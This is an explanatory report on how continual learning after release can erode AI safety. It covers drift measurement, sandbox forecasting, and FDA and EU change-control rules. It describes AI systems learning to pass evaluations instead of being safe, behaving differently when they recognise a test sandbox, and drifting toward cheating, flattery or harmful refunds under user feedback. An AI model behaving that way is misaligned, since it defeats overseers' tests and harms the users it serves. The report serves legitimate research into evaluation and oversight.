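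Before measuring drift, Kaplan checked how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Each of 40 set-ups (a model version with fixed settings) answered every question twice, so the true difference between its two sets of answers was zero. On self-interest, the two results typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons on self-interest, 1 of 40 on oversight and none on harmful requests. A 5% error rate would produce about two false alarms in 40, so the intervals are not too narrow.

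Even a 5% false alarm rate is a nuisance for a system that changes often. A developer who updated a system every five hours and ran one such comparison after each update would get a false alarm about every four days.

The instrument can also miss real drift. Kaplan reports the smallest drift that it would detect 80% of the time:

minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

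A measured difference must reach 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. If the true drift is 0.84 standard errors above this threshold, the measured difference will be significant in about four out of five tests.

The smallest change in self-interest that the test could reliably detect was about 3 points for a Qwen model with 9 billion weights that reasons before it answers. It was 6.5 to 11 points for the same model with reasoning switched off and for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. For harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, so a model that started complying with ten more harmful requests in every hundred would often pass.

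Halving the smallest detectable difference takes four times as many questions, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number. A better classifier would help much less, because most of the noise came from the models' own randomness. When the current classifier scored 600 answers a second time, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Any consistent bias in the classifier mostly cancels out, since it rates both versions in the same way.

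### Drift that reasoning hides

Kaplan then deliberately caused drift by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 answers to medical questions, some of them subtly harmful. Kaplan compared each model with the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers, to separate the effect of harmful content from that of fine-tuning itself. The table gives the drift on self-interest in percentage points.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
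|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama, which has no reasoning phase | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

The first two rows come from the same weights. A developer who tested the model only with reasoning on would have found nothing wrong, even though three-quarters of its training answers were harmful. Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, and the drift would then appear in use.

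At a harmful share of 75%, letting the model write 256 tokens of reasoning before answering hid most of the drift, cutting it from about 21 points to 5. The written reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so the model doesn't seem to have been concealing bad intentions. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning allows the original safety training to influence the answer again.

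A single overall score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run with seven kinds of question, the overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the score for self-interest questions alone worsened by about 18 points.

Looking inside the network might avoid some of these problems. Oxford AIGI suggests checking after each update whether the internal features that produce refusals are still intact. If researchers had identified 50 such features, they could check those instead of trying many prompts, and they might see damage before it affected behaviour. Kaplan's results give this idea mixed support. When 75% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, an internal measure of power-seeking had already made 71% of its full shift, while the answers with reasoning had hardly changed. But fine-tuning on correct advice alone had already moved that measure about twice as far as the harmful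 content then did, without making the model's answers more self-interested. An alarm based on this measure would therefore also go off when a system learned something harmless.

Kaplan could correct for this by comparing each model with a copy trained on harmless data, but a company whose system learns from its customers has no such copy. The experiments also covered only two small models and a single round of deliberate fine-tuning, so nobody knows yet how well the instrument works on a system that learns from use.

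### Testing many possible histories

Comparisons like Kaplan's measure how much a system has already changed. If every user's copy learns separately, the developer can't run hundreds of questions on each copy after each session. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose studying how a system's behaviour could change over time. They describe behaviour as a profile of capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as refusing or flattering). Under their proposal, evaluators would find out which profiles the system could develop and how likely each is, then forecast how a particular copy's profile will change.

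For the first task, they propose a sandbox, a controlled environment that works like this:

1. Start many copies of the system from the version intended for release.
2. Give each copy a different history over many sessions. Evaluators can write the inputs, simulated users can react to what the system does, or the system can choose its own next task.
3. Provide feedback from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own assessment, and let the system learn as it would in use.
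4. At regular intervals, switch learning off, test the copy's capabilities and propensities, and switch learning on again.

Switching learning off during tests matters because a system could otherwise learn from them. Oxford AIGI warns that a system under constant evaluation might learn to pass evaluations instead of learning to be safe.

For the delivery robot, evaluators might run 300 copies, each in a different simulated hospital for three months. If 12 copies start blocking fire exits, about 4% of such histories lead to that behaviour, and the records may show what the 12 had in common. If no copy does, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing no cases among 300 copies (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

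The sandbox records can then serve as training data for a monitor. Each example contains a copy's state at one time, the interactions that followed, and the profile that the tests later measured. The monitor uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the profile from the state and interactions. Its probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the copies it gives a 10% chance of becoming unsafe do become unsafe. It should also flag copies that are becoming hard to predict and input sequences that look like an attack.

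Pacchiardi and colleagues argue for this programme but report no test of it. They cite one existing small-scale example, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context.

Realistic histories may be hard to produce. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that an agent's memory after months of work contains long chains of cause and effect. Evaluators could generate a memory of the same size, but it is much harder to make its entries depend on each other in the same way. The system might also recognise the sandbox and behave differently there.

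### Where forecasts could fail

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles that more computing power might not remove. The first is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. If two copies start a distance g₀ apart and the gap after time t is g₀e^(λt), a forecast stays useful until the gap reaches some limit G, which happens at

t = ln(G/g₀) / λ

The growth rate λ is called a Lyapunov exponent. Suppose a copy's state is measured with an error of 0.001, the gap doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless when the gap reaches 1. The forecast then lasts about ten days, since 2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000. Measuring the state a thousand times more precisely would add only another ten days.

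The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour it settles into from many starting points. The refund agent's habit of giving refunds could become one, since each refund may earn another high rating and strengthen the habit. A sandbox might never have revealed this pattern, however many histories it produced, if no simulated customer ever made an unreasonable request.

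In both cases it is much easier to show that the problem exists than to rule it out. Testers can demonstrate sensitivity by finding one pair of copies that start almost alike and end up far apart, but a thousand runs without such a pair don't prove that none exists. An attacker can also search for inputs that ordinary use would rarely produce.

Developers could avoid some of this through design. A contractive update rule brings nearby states closer together, as repeated retraining does in the theory of performative prediction when ε < γ/β. Gated adaptation limits a system's accumulated experience to what the forecasts can cover, so a robot with a ten-day forecast horizon would learn for at most ten days between resets. A circuit breaker pauses or reverses learning when the monitor can no longer track the system. Rewards for novelty make a system harder to predict but also help it leave an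 attractor.

Oxford AIGI proposes a similar limit, a "drift bound", which would require a new evaluation once a system has moved a set distance from the version that passed. The distance would be hard to choose. The model trained with RL to answer only as Alice had moved just log 2 by one KL measure, yet it failed every question with the other label.

In response to objections, Pacchiardi and colleagues also argue that filtering a system's outputs is not enough. Filters will still catch plainly harmful outputs, but they may miss new abilities and tendencies or detect them too late. The group also sees limits in borrowing from traditional research on continual learning, where experimenters test a system on everything after each step. That works for a short list of defined tasks, but a general-purpose assistant has no such list and may learn separately for each user.

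The most serious objection is that every general-purpose learner may be chaotic or have many attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this possibility and say that only experiments on current systems can settle it. If it is true, developers might have to keep the periods of learning between full evaluations short and lose part of the benefit of letting systems learn during use.

### Whether continued learning makes systems less safe

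Researchers also disagree about whether developers should want systems to keep learning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* mostly sets out the dangers. Before release, developers can choose the training tasks, remove those that reward cheating and add examples of good conduct. After release, a learning agent gets whatever tasks its users bring, and its behavior shifts toward what scores well on them. The post compares this with people whose pay depends on billable hours becoming less honest about how they spend their time.

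According to the post, capable agents will also reflect on their goals. An agent told to be both helpful and harmless will meet cases where the two conflict, and may decide that one always comes first. A learning agent can store that conclusion and, if agents share a memory, pass it on. This part of the argument is speculative, and the post says that some such changes would be improvements.

Existing safeguards could also stop working. Some developers remove dangerous material from a model's initial training text. An agent that keeps learning could pick up the same material later, and an attacker could supply it one harmless-looking piece at a time.

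In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), RL researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton emphasise that continued learning could also make a system safer. A fixed system can't adjust when equipment breaks or society changes, but an agent that learns from experience could notice that its behaviour is causing concern or distress and change it. A badly chosen reward could also be improved step by step in response to people's reactions. They don't claim that this guarantees good behaviour, and they acknowledge that agents pursuing long-term goals by themselves give people fewer opportunities to intervene.

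The LessWrong post also lists some benefits. If an agent stores what it learns as ordinary text, a person or a monitoring program can read it. Developers could quickly retrain an agent that had handled a new situation badly, instead of adding another instruction to its prompt. An agent that remembers its past actions could also explain them better, if it is honest. The post considers learning much less dangerous when the updates are readable and can't take the system arbitrarily far from the tested version. One drawback is that an agent can copy readable files more easily than its weights.

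Much of this dispute depends on the feedback. An agent can correct itself if the person giving feedback notices the harm and dislikes it, as when a robot spills something in front of a nurse. But the customer who received an undeserved refund was happy, and many users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. In such cases the feedback reinforces the harmful behavior, and an agent that learns faster gets worse sooner. Self-correction also comes too late if the first mistake is irreversible, as with the unmarked button that sets off the sprinklers.

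Readable memories are an advantage, but the memory-trap experiments showed that even fairly narrow notes can lead to unsafe actions. Someone who reads the notes therefore still has to test what the agent does with them.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Medical regulators have already had to decide how much a product may change after they approve it. In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally has to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A 2019 FDA discussion paper gives examples for software, such as a change that introduces a new risk of significant harm or weakens the measures that control such a risk. Under this rule, a device that learns could need a new application for each important update.

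In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, after which changes that follow the plan need no new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts:

- a description of each planned change;
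- a protocol for making and testing the changes, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests, the results a new version must achieve and the way users will receive it;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests keep the risks under control.

The FDA (2025) has since reissued this guidance and still asks for the same three elements. The guidance covers changes that people make and changes that software makes automatically, which the agency calls "continuous learning". But when the 2024 version appeared, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices on the market were still "locked", meaning their algorithms couldn't change over time.

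Suppose a company sells software that warns nurses when a patient's condition is getting worse. Its approved plan lets it retrain the model on data from new hospitals in order to reduce false alarms. Each new version must still detect at least 95% of 400 known emergencies from hospitals that supplied no training data. (The example and its figures are invented.)

The first retrained version detects 386 of the 400 emergencies, or 96.5%, and gives a third fewer false alarms. The company may release it without asking the FDA again. The next version gives even fewer false alarms but detects only 372 emergencies, or 93%. Releasing it would break the plan, even if nurses preferred it.

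A later version passes the test and can also predict emergencies six hours ahead. The company can't add these predictions under the plan, because the plan doesn't mention them. Nurses would use a prediction differently from an alarm, and nobody has tested how often the predictions are wrong. The company would probably need to submit a new application.

The test in this plan can pass a version that is too weak. A version that detects 94% of emergencies in the long run would still detect at least 380 out of 400 about 23% of the time by chance. A company that retrained every week and released every version that passed would eventually release one that was slightly too weak. A larger test set or a stricter pass mark would reduce this risk.

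Under the 2024 guidance, a device whose maker breaks its change plan would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seek its seizure or a court order. The guidance also recommends using the labelling to tell users that the device has a change plan and what has changed.

Another rule limits gradual decline. Many devices reach the market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version from before the planned changes. This prevents small losses from adding up unnoticed, as it does when a developer compares each new model with a fixed older one. A changed version can become the standard for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

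### The European rules

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for systems it classes as high-risk. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider didn't plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

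Article 43 applies this to systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to the system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. If the warning software came under these rules, the planned retraining could go ahead without a new assessment. The six-hour forecasts were not in the plan and could amount to a new purpose, in which case the provider would need a new assessment.

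Article 15 requires providers to limit feedback loops by designing learning systems so that biased outputs influence later inputs as little as possible. This would apply to lenders like the bank whose predictions helped to cause defaults.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

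### Rules for general-purpose models

Change plans suit products with a narrow purpose. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) examines what would happen if general-purpose models learned from everyday use, which no AI laboratory had yet offered in a robust form. Parts of the EU's AI Act and of California's law SB 53 apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a rough measure of ability. If a model gains abilities while people use it, that measure becomes less reliable. An audit before release would also miss whatever the model learned later, for example in a university laboratory.

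It would be harder to decide who is responsible for harm. In one of Wilf-Townsend's examples, a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, another company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's ordinary use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The insurance agent causes the change unintentionally and has no way to test for it. The developer knows how to test models but no longer controls what this one learns.

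Regulators might respond by monitoring each user's copy, which Wilf-Townsend warns could invade people's privacy. They might instead regulate how developers allow their models to change, as the FDA does for medical devices. The maker of the warning software can list the changes it expects and a test for each, but the maker of a general-purpose assistant would have to do the same for everything that millions of users might teach it.
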